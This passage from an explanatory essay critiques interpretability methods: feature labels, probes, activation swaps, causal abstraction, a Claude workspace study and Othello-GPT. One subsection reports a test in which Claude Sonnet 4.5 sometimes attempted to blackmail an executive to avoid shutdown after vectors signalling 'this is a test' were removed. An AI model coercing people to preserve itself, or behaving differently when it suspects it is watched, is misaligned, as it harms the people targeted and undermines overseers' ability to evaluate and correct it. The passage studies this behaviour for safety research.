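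Absorption is worse for labelling than ordinary feature splitting. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with uppercase and lowercase L, which a researcher can easily describe or combine. But nobody would guess from the label "starts with S" that a latent doesn't fire on "short". A latent for deceptive behaviour could have similar gaps, and someone using it to detect deception might not discover them until it missed a case.

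### Good scores from random networks

If a high score meant that an SAE had found something the model learned, SAEs trained on random networks should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several versions whose weights were random. They had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE, then scored the labels with fuzzing.

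The scores for trained and random networks were often similar. The difference was clearer in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the scores differed between trained and random one-layer transformers. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell to about chance.

This may explain why random networks can do well. A random network usually gives each token its own consistent vector, so an SAE can find latents that activate on particular tokens. In an untrained Pythia model, one latent's three top examples all contained the word "trainers". Its label included "people who train others", although one of the examples was about Asics shoes.

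Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and a good label. Latents from random networks tended to have lower entropy, and their labels got worse as entropy increased.

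A label for a latent in a random network can be accurate even though the network didn't learn the concept. For example, "the word 'trainers'" is a correct label for a latent that activates only on "trainers". Heap and colleagues claim that the average score is weak evidence that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more.

### When the probe learns the concept

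A probe trained on labelled examples has a different problem, because it can compute the concept itself. No linear probe on the toy layer can separate red cubes and blue eggs from the other objects. A probe with a hidden layer can learn to separate them perfectly, but it does so by computing the grouping from colour and shape, which the network doesn't do.

Hewitt and Liang's control task can detect when a probe has memorised labels for individual words. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be category 7. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

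Suppose two probes both identify parts of speech with 97% accuracy, but one gets 92% on the control task and the other gets 70%. The first has a selectivity of only 5 points, so it may have done well on the real task by memorising words. The second has a selectivity of 27 points, so parts of speech are more likely to be easy to read from the activations. Low selectivity doesn't prove that the activations lack this information, because a probe that can memorise words may also be using it.

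Some of Huang and colleagues' results also show how much a probe can contribute. They trained linear probes to match GPT-4's explanations using either random neurons or neurons with similar explanations, and got these F1 scores:

| Number of neurons | Random neurons | Neurons with similar explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

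Without a probe, a single random neuron scored 0.00. With 16 neurons, it hardly mattered which ones the probe used. This may be because information about most concepts is spread over the whole layer, or because the probes learned much of the task from their training examples. Training the same probes on random labels would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, a successful probe on 16 neurons is little evidence of whether those neurons' labels are right.

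### Testing a label

Researchers would catch most of these failures if they sampled weak activations as well as strong ones and searched separately for inputs that fit the label but leave the feature inactive. The search is harder than the sampling because it needs a way of finding inputs that doesn't rely on the feature's activations. Chanin and colleagues could discover the problem with "short" because anyone can check a word's first letter. It would be much harder to list every kind of deception.

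Minimal pairs are inputs that differ only in the property of interest. For the Arabic-script latent, we could write the same Arabic sentence in Arabic script and in Latin letters. If the latent responded to both, it would be detecting something about the language and not only the script. For the "red" unit, we could change only the colour of a car in a picture. Edits can have side effects, so it helps to compare them with irrelevant edits, as Hesse and colleagues did with random patches.

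Researchers can also choose a label using one dataset and test it on others, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. The song-title label for neuron 221 would have failed this test. Comparisons with random directions and random networks show whether a good label is surprising.

Yan and colleagues prove how large a test set needs to be. Their first guarantee assumes that the list of candidate concepts is finite and that the test images are independent random samples from the range of inputs one cares about. For accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the concept agree, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's measured accuracy is within

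r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

of its true accuracy, where |C| is the number of candidates and n the number of images. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023. The concept that scores highest in the test is then at most 0.046 worse than the best candidate.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a label when the concept is rare. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a unit activates on 5% of images, while the concept appears in only 0.1%. The label is 95% accurate, because on most images the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. Recall is 0.90, but precision is under 0.02, so nearly all the images that activate the unit lack the concept.

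It's also hard to measure recall for such a concept. Only about 10 of the 10,000 images contain it, and the error bound calculated from 10 images is 0.73, which is practically useless. To bring the bound down to 0.05, we would need about 2,100 images with the concept. Collecting those directly is much easier than sampling the roughly 2.1 million random images it would take to find that many.

This guarantee doesn't ensure that the right concept is on the list. A second guarantee comes closer. It applies to a method that resamples the test images many times, chooses a label each time, and reports a set of the most frequent labels. Yan and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept, but they assume that the concept is a candidate and beats every other by a fixed margin. If every shiny tube in the range of images is a plane, "plane" and "shiny tube"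 score the same, and the assumption fails. The proof also treats the resampled runs as independent, although they all draw on the same images. If those images are unrepresentative, nearly all the runs could produce the wrong label, so I would put more weight on the first guarantee.

### What a label claims

We can write a label as a claim about a feature's activation a(x), a concept c and a range of inputs R:

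for every x in R, a(x) > t exactly when x has c.

The threshold t determines which of the feature's activation values count as active. The label is a hypothesis about which inputs in the range R make the feature active. Few labels are exactly true, so researchers should report precision and recall, along with t and R.

Labels that seem to conflict can each be right for a different range of inputs. The altered unit in InceptionV1 detects feathers in photographs and doughnuts in synthetic images. Metamers also show that a label that works for photographs can fail for other images.

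Bricken and colleagues' precision figures for the Arabic-script latent apply to text like the model's training data. They measured sensitivity as a correlation instead of as recall, so we can't tell from their figures what share of Arabic tokens the latent misses.

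## Whether changing an activation shows that the model uses a concept

Even an accurate label only describes when a feature is active. To test whether the model uses the feature, researchers can remove it, strengthen it, or swap in its value from another input. These interventions can lead to different conclusions about the same feature.

Suppose training left two extra neurons in the toy network's middle layer. The copy neuron always has the same value as the colour neuron, but the last layer ignores it. The idle neuron is 0 for every picture, but the last layer would respond if it changed, because wherever the scores used to contain colour, they now contain colour + 2 × idle. The network outputs the same words as before. We can show it a blue egg, which gives "blegg", and change one neuron at a time:

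| Neuron | Can a probe read colour from it? | Set it to 0 | Add 2 to it | Swap in its value from a red cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | "regg" and "blegg" tie | "regg" | "regg" |
| Copy | Yes | "blegg" | "blegg" | "blegg" |
| Idle | No | "blegg" | "regg" | "blegg" |

Adding to the idle neuron's activation changes the word, although no picture activates that neuron. So adding a feature shows how later layers would respond to it, but that response may play no part in how the model normally works.

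Removing a feature gives better evidence that the model normally uses it, because removal takes away something the model had. But almost any damage can make an output worse, and removing a feature can leave the output unchanged even when the model does use it. If the last layer used the average of the colour and copy neurons, setting the colour neuron to 0 would only halve that average, and the output would still be "blegg".

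Swapping is usually more informative than either, because a hypothesis about what the feature represents predicts a specific new output, and the new value is one the feature takes naturally.

### Concepts a probe can read but the model doesn't need

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for the equivalent of the copy neuron in BERT. They took a property that a probe could read from BERT's activations, used iterative null-space projection to delete it, and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any deletion. Some of their results, rounded, were:

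| Property | Probe accuracy before deletion | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation (41 kinds) | 76% | 7% | 12% |

The probe detected information about the starts of phrases, since always giving the more common answer would have scored only 59%. But BERT predicted words just as well without this information. Removing the part-of-speech directions did make its predictions worse, and the control shows that most of the damage came from losing those directions in particular.

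The last row shows why the control is necessary. Removing grammatical relations hurt performance by far the most, but it meant removing more than 700 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing that many at random hurt almost as much, so the experiment provides little evidence about grammatical relations specifically.

These results also cover only one task, predicting words, and BERT might need information about where phrases start for a different task. Null-space projection also has the problems Harding described, so a drop in accuracy can come partly from losing related properties.

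### Features that detect a concept but don't produce it

A direction that classifies a concept accurately can also change other concepts when we add it to an activation. We saw that the probe w = (1, 0.5) classifies the toy network's colours perfectly. If we try to turn the blue egg red by adding three times this direction, its colour and shape values go from (−1, −1) to (2, 0.5). The network then outputs "rube" instead of "regg", because adding the direction changed the shape too.

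*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detection and steering on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. For detection, each method had to tell texts containing the concept from texts without it. For steering, it had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

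| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent, chosen for detecting the concept | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts and among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detected a concept raised their detection score a lot but did not improve their steering. The concepts came from the labels of SAE latents, which if anything should have helped the SAEs.

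Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, explain part of this by giving each latent two scores. Both scores use the tokens that get the highest values when the latent's decoder direction is multiplied by the unembedding matrix. The input score is high if those tokens also activate the latent, and the output score is high if amplifying the latent makes the model more likely to produce them. Few latents scored highly on both. Discarding latents with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold and made SAEs competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

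A latent that fails to steer the model might still be a good detector of a concept. The model might even rely on it, for example to select which of several later computations to run, without the latent ever making the model mention the concept. Whether steering works well or poorly is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses a feature.

### The subspace-patching illusion

The idle neuron has the same value for every picture, so swapping its value between pictures changes nothing. But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the problem with the idle neuron can still arise when researchers swap along a direction that mixes several neurons.

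We can write the relevant part of the toy layer as (colour, copy, idle), so blue objects are (−1, −1, 0) and red objects are (1, 1, 0). Take the direction u = (0, 1, 1)/√2, which mixes the copy and idle neurons equally and leaves out the colour neuron. To swap along it:

1. The blue egg's dot product with u is −1/√2 and the red cube's is 1/√2, so the difference is √2.
2. We add √2 × u = (0, 1, 1) to the blue egg's activation, which gives (−1, 0, 1).
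3. The last layer computes colour + 2 × idle = −1 + 2 = 1, the value for a red object, and the network outputs "regg".

The same calculation works for every pair of objects, so u has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, the same as the real colour neuron. But u combines the copy neuron, which carries information about colour but is ignored by the network, with the idle neuron, which can affect the output but is normally unused. The swap takes the difference between the two objects from the copy neuron and injects it into the idle neuron. A researcher who relied on the accuracy score would wrongly conclude that the network stores colour in u.

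A larger swap reveals the mistake. If we replace the values of both the copy and idle neurons with the red cube's, the activation becomes (−1, 1, 0), and the output is still "blegg". It's strange for a swap along one direction to change the output when swapping the whole plane that contains it doesn't.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. Swapping one direction in a particular layer shifted the model's preference between the two names, while swapping the layer's entire activation had almost no effect. After they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the rest of the network, swapping it shifted the preference much less. This is a particular concern for distributed alignment search, which looks for any direction that makes swaps succeed, because u meets that standard as well as the true direction does.

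Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who work on distributed alignment search, replied that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The objection to the definition is somewhat persuasive. Almost any direction a researcher finds will have some part that has no effect on the next layer, because the direction doesn't match that layer's weights exactly. That alone can't make the direction an illusion. In the toy network the answer is clear because we know the idle neuron never changes, but in a real network, a part that varies only a little might be unimportant noise or a weak version of the real signal. Researchers still need to check their swaps, whichever argument they accept. A swap that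 works only along one narrow direction, or that produces activations no input does, such as (−1, 0, 1), needs more evidence than a high score.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

In the previous example, the researcher could choose any direction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if they can choose any reversible map between activations and an algorithm's variables. They proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, causal abstraction then becomes trivial: any network matches any algorithm for its task. In outline, the assumptions are:

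- There are countably many possible inputs, as there are for text.
- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would produce any output one might want.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The proof works because the map itself can compute the algorithm's variables. Each input has its own activation, so the map can identify the input and assign it the values those variables should have. When a swap produces a new combination of values, the map looks up an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer, and the assumptions guarantee that one exists. We saw a small case of this when a re-encoding let Match qualify as a variable, but Sutter and colleagues' result covers every algorithm that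 fits the network's layers.

They then showed that trained maps can do this in practice. They tested language models with random weights on the Mary and John task, using reversible neural networks as the maps. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the last assumption, but the maps still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The random networks clearly hadn't learned an algorithm for finding the right name.

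Researchers can limit what the map computes by allowing only linear maps, as the original version of distributed alignment search does, but this assumes that models represent concepts linearly, which is part of what researchers would like to test. If a linear map fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, the network might have a nonlinear representation, or the nonlinear map might have computed the concept itself. Probes with hidden layers have the same problem, but in distributed alignment search the map also controls the intervention.

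There are several less drastic ways to limit the map:

- Researchers can report how accuracy rises as they allow more complex maps, and prefer a simple map that does well to a complex one that does slightly better.
- They can fit the same kind of map to a random network. If it does as well there, the score says nothing about training.
- They can test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it, such as new names, since a map that has memorised inputs should do badly on them.
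- They can reject swaps that produce activations far from any the network produces naturally.

None of these determines exactly how complex a map may be. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction isn't enough without an assumption about how models encode information. That seems right, but it's less damaging than it may sound, because we don't have to assume that models encode everything linearly. For a particular network, one could try to justify an assumption by examining what information the next layer's weights can extract.

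### Stating what a causal claim assumes

In response to problems like these, two position papers from 2026 recommend that researchers be more explicit. Joshi and colleagues want each study to specify its estimand, intervention class and equivalence class. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the study's question if measured perfectly. The intervention class is the set of changes needed to measure it. The equivalence class is the set of all hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well.

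For the network with the extra neurons, the estimand could be how often a swap changes the colour part of the word as predicted, across all 16 pairs of objects. u and the colour neuron are in the same equivalence class if the only interventions are swaps along a single direction, but not if we also swap whole planes. Listing the interventions explicitly therefore lets a reader see which experiment is missing.

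If sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's data, no amount of that data will separate a direction for sentiment from one for topic. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one. You can't tell them apart by looking at or weighing them, but you can with a magnet.

How finely a researcher must separate the elements of a representation depends on the purpose. Classification only requires that the two classes remain linearly separable. Steering requires finding the right subspace, but the choice of directions within it may not matter. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements.

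Their framework also explains why a successful swap doesn't justify calling a component "the mechanism". The swap shows that the component is sufficient to change the output on average, but not that it is necessary or that nothing else could play the same role. They class necessity as a counterfactual question: for this input, would the output have been different without the component? Counterfactuals are much easier to test in neural networks than in medicine, because we can run the same prompt again with a single change, while nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo under identical conditions. The harder part is deciding what "without the component" means, because setting it to zero, to its average or to its value from another prompt can give different answers.

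Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the kind of evidence behind each claim with the kind its wording seemed to require. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. That proportion depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely by convention. Joshi and colleagues present the work as a pilot study of wording, not a count of false findings.

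The second paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026), borrows a norm from econometrics. Economists who claim that one thing causes another are expected to state the assumptions under which their data would show it. Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to:

1. state in the abstract whether they claim causation or only association;
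2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing them;
4. test each core assumption, show what happens if it is violated, or say what evidence would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

One assumption listed for swapping activations is that the swap doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits. The swap along u violates this assumption. A researcher who had to write the assumption down would have good reason to try the larger swap.

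Lin and Liu support their proposal with an audit of ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction, activation patching and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some. Five treated a measure such as the effect of an ablation as support for a causal claim without separately explaining why it would identify the cause, and three more partly did this. The two papers that kept the measure separate from the causal claim were both mainly about how such measures can fail.

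The sample is small, Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and a single person coded them. They also make mistakes, such as saying that Bricken and colleagues studied GPT-2, when that work was on a one-layer transformer. They then had two people code 30 papers and again found no dedicated section in any of them. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could hardly have found a section in the main text. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was low (a Cohen's κ of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Depending on how one resolves disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a measure for an argument.

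The audit is therefore weak evidence of how widespread the problem is. The case for disclosure doesn't depend much on the audit, because examples like u already show that a perfect score can come from the wrong direction. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might copy the same list of assumptions into every paper. A required test of each assumption would be harder to fake.

### Swapping unspoken concepts in Claude

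A recent study of large production models used removal, addition and swapping on the same kind of direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) looked for concepts that Anthropic's Claude models are in a position to mention, whether or not they do. For a given layer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the activation affects the final layer at the same token and all later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix

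J = E[∂h_final/∂h]

and multiplied it by the unembedding matrix W_U. Each row of W_U J is a vector for one token in the vocabulary, and its dot product with an activation measures, roughly, how far that activation disposes the model to say the token at some point. They call this method the Jacobian lens.

To swap two concepts, they put the two tokens' vectors into a matrix V, calculated how much of each vector the activation contains, and exchanged the two amounts:

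h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and σ swaps the two entries of c. The part of the activation outside the plane of these two vectors stays the same.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" to complete. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the swap made the answer that fits the new concept the most likely one in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

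Getting the model to answer "6" by swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector is much better evidence of use than getting it to say "ant" would be. The vectors are defined by their effect on what the model says, so adding the vector for a word should make that word more likely, but the definition doesn't require the "ant" vector to produce a "6". The "spider" vector might already contain some of the "8" vector, which could also explain the result. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

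*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts. One of these experts, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the paper on the patching illusion, found these swaps more compelling than what the lens could read. He reports replicating the workspace paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He also warns that errors in the vectors probably matter more for interventions than for reading, because an ablation then removes only part of the concept and the noise in the vector can disturb other things.

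#### Used for one task and not another

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said the passage was in French. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

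The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all of these tasks, yet the concept was necessary for some and apparently irrelevant to others. Someone who had tested only the continuation might have compared it to the copy neuron. The model must use some other information about the language to continue the text, because otherwise it couldn't write fluent Spanish. The claim that the model uses the concept "Spanish" is therefore too vague to test unless we say which vehicle we mean and for which task.

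#### A small component with most of the effect

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that their vectors have a special role. They made a separate vector for each of many concepts by averaging activations, then split each one into a part built from a few lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they tried to swap the model's choice for another, swapping the lens part put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

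Part of this difference is built into the method, as the toy network shows. The last layer's colour term is colour + 2 × idle, so the equivalent of a lens vector is (1, 0, 2). The difference between a red and a blue activation is (2, 2, 0). We can split that difference into (0.4, 0, 0.8), which lies along the lens vector, and a remainder of (1.6, 2, −0.8). The first part changes the colour term by 0.4 + 1.6 = 2, which is the entire effect, and the remainder changes it by 1.6 − 1.6 = 0. The lens part has only 10% of the difference's squared length, and most of that lies along the idle neuron. In a linear network, this split always puts the whole effect into the lens part, whether or not the network has a special set of representations. Claude isn't linear, but the lens vectors come from a linear approximation to it, so we should expect something similar.

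The equivalent test on unspoken concepts is harder to explain this way, because the output isn't the word whose vector the researchers swapped. Over 90 questions, swapping the lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values in later layers, the success rate fell to 6%. This suggests that most of the remainder's effect also passes through the lens vectors in later layers.

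#### Removing signs that a scenario is a test

The removal experiments support broader but less precise conclusions. In a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the vectors for 28 tokens like these, the share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model also attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before.

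This is good evidence that something in those 28 vectors contributed to the model's behaviour. It's weaker evidence that the relevant concept was "this is a test", because removing so many directions at once could have disturbed other things. Removing the vectors for 28 unrelated words would help distinguish these explanations. Since the model still refused in 93% of runs, recognising the test can't be the only reason it behaves well.

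#### One swap, several questions

If we ask only about legs, the swap from "spider" to "ant" doesn't show which concept the vector stands for, because a vector for "eight-legged animal" would give the same result as one for "spider". A vector for a concept should also change the answers to other questions about that concept. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to the correct ones for China.

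Of 192 such swaps, involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the predicted answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures were cases where the lens had shown little sign of the original concept. Gurnee and colleagues say that, for numbers, the model might not use this kind of representation for the task, or it might use one that doesn't align with the vectors for number words.

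## Two published concept claims tested against the criteria

A claim that a model has a concept can go wrong in at least nine ways, and there is a test for each. The last column of the table shows which claim each test supports: that the concept is readable from the activations, that some internal item detects it, or that later layers use it.

| Criterion | Test | Control | What failure would mean | Claim it supports |
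|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated concept and range of inputs | Write both down precisely enough for someone else to sort new inputs | Have a second person sort them | There is no definite claim to test | All three |
| Sensitivity | Measure how well the internal state predicts the concept | The same probe on a random network, and a predictor that sees only simple properties of the input | The information is missing, or the probe can't read it | Readable |
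| Specificity | Check what share of the inputs that activate the item have the concept | Sample weak activations as well as strong ones | The item responds to something broader | Detected |
| Invariance to irrelevant change | Hold the concept fixed and vary other things | Edits of a similar size that do change the concept | The item mixes the concept with something else | Detected |
| Use by later layers | Remove or swap the item and compare the output with a prediction made beforehand | Random directions, and a swap of the whole space around the item | Later layers may ignore the item | Used |
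| Possible misrepresentation | Find inputs where the state is wrong, correct it, and see whether the output improves | The same edit where the state was already right | The state can't explain the model's mistakes | Used |
| Survival against rival concepts | Test inputs on which the rivals disagree | Include rivals that would make the finding dull | The label is one of several that fit | Detected |
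| Stability across methods and seeds | Repeat the search with another method or seed | See how well results from random networks agree | The finding may come from the method | Detected |
| Transfer to new inputs | Test new topics, formats or tasks without refitting | Refit there, to see whether the information is still present | The claim holds only for the original range | All three, over a wider range |

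Five of these rows come from Harding's conditions and Pohl and colleagues' dimensions. Few published claims have enough evidence to fill in the whole table, but two come close. One is that a network trained on the board game Othello represents the board, and the other is that language models represent whether a statement is true.

### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token represents the square where a disc is placed. The training data included neither the rules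 nor the state of the board.

The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That version still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it can't simply have memorised games.

The concept is easy to state. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the board after t moves as a function of those moves, given a convention for which token stands for which square and a rule for how each move changes the board. A short program can therefore label every square in every position. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict these labels and got the following error rates in the best layer:

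| Probe for black, white or empty | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes seem to have found some information about the board, since guessing "empty" every time gives a higher error rate, 47%. But the linear probe on the trained network did only slightly better than a probe that identified the empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc at random, which would be wrong about half of 47% of the time, or 23.5%. The list of moves is almost enough to identify the empty squares, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there.

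The two-layer probe did far better, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions, a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board. The random network is a useful control for this. The same kind of probe, trained on its activations, still got a quarter of the squares wrong, so it couldn't work out the board from just any scrambled record of the moves.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a more direct control, which is to compare a probe with what one can predict without the network. The floor is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score possible from all of it. If R² is the share of the variation that the probe predicts, its normalised score is

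U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one test, Garg used a probe to look for a quantity that small transformers needed to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. When Garg changed the kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U, which measures how far the probe's R² lies from the floor to the ceiling, went from 0.78 to 0.82. A probe that scores worse on new inputs doesn't necessarily fail the transfer criterion, because the new inputs may contain less information.

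Garg also reexamined four well-known probing studies, including the ones on Othello and truth, using a floor calculated from the input text alone. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others. In Othello, the linear probe for black and white scored about the same as the floor.

### From black and white to mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg kept the linear probe but relabelled each square as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from 75% to over 99% in the later layers. In Garg's comparison, this version is well above the floor.

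(Their own baseline is harder to interpret. They report an accuracy of about 35% for a linear probe on a random network, when always guessing the most likely state of each square would score 62%. A trained probe should at least learn to do that.)

A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let colour be +1 for black and −1 for white, let owner be +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and let turn be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

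colour = owner × turn

This is the same case as the grouping of red cubes with blue eggs, which a linear probe can't read but a two-layer probe can compute. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes probably worked because the network had done nearly all of the computation and the probes only had to do the last step.

It also makes sense for the network to store the owner. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rule for legal moves refers only to a player's own discs and the opponent's. A network that stores the owner can therefore use the same weights for both players, without having to account for whose turn it is each time, as it would if it stored the colour.

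Besides the probe, the model's attention heads provide evidence for this. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to moves made by the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's moves. Each head therefore alternates between odd and even moves as the game goes on, which would be strange for a network that tracked black and white.

The change of labels makes negative results from probes look like much weaker evidence. The first experiments suggested that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear only because the researchers had probed for a concept that people find natural but the network apparently doesn't use. Nanda and colleagues call this "projecting our preconceptions".

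They go further and suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second seems more natural because Newton's law uses the square. But the example also suggests that the choice isn't just a matter of taste, since in both cases the computation that uses the value gives us a reason to prefer one description.

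### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses its board representation, Li and colleagues changed the activation by gradient descent until the probe read a different state for one square. They repeated this in every later layer, because those layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. They then took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. These errors averaged 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it.

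A second set of edits created boards that no legal game could reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This drop is hard to explain if the network has only memorized which moves tend to follow others.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer:

| Change to one square | No edit | Gradient descent | Adding a direction |
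|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the disc | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

These are strong results, although "no edit" is a lenient baseline. A random edit of the same size would be a better control, but it is very unlikely to make the network predict almost exactly the legal moves for a board chosen in advance. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) makes the test stricter in another way, by using only edits that change the set of legal moves, because otherwise an edit that did nothing could count as a success.

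Flipping one disc in one position can't show whether the network uses color or ownership, because changing a disc's color also changes whether it is "mine" or "yours". Testing the same direction on both players' turns can distinguish the two. If the network uses ownership rather than color, a fixed direction for "mine" should work on every turn, while a fixed direction for "black" would have opposite effects on alternate turns. Nanda and colleagues use fixed directions, and their test games presumably stop on both players' turns.

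Adding a direction is also weaker evidence than swapping in a natural value, because the added direction could work through something like the toy network's idle neuron. Other researchers have studied the neurons that seem to read the board, which helps address this concern.

### The "bag of heuristics" objection

People keep track of an Othello game by updating the board after every move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to update the board one move at a time in a game that can last 60 moves, so it must compute the board some other way.

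Lin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the network uses a large collection of local rules. One neuron roughly follows this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it's sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. It also applies only to these squares, not to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that the network also has a more general algorithm, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

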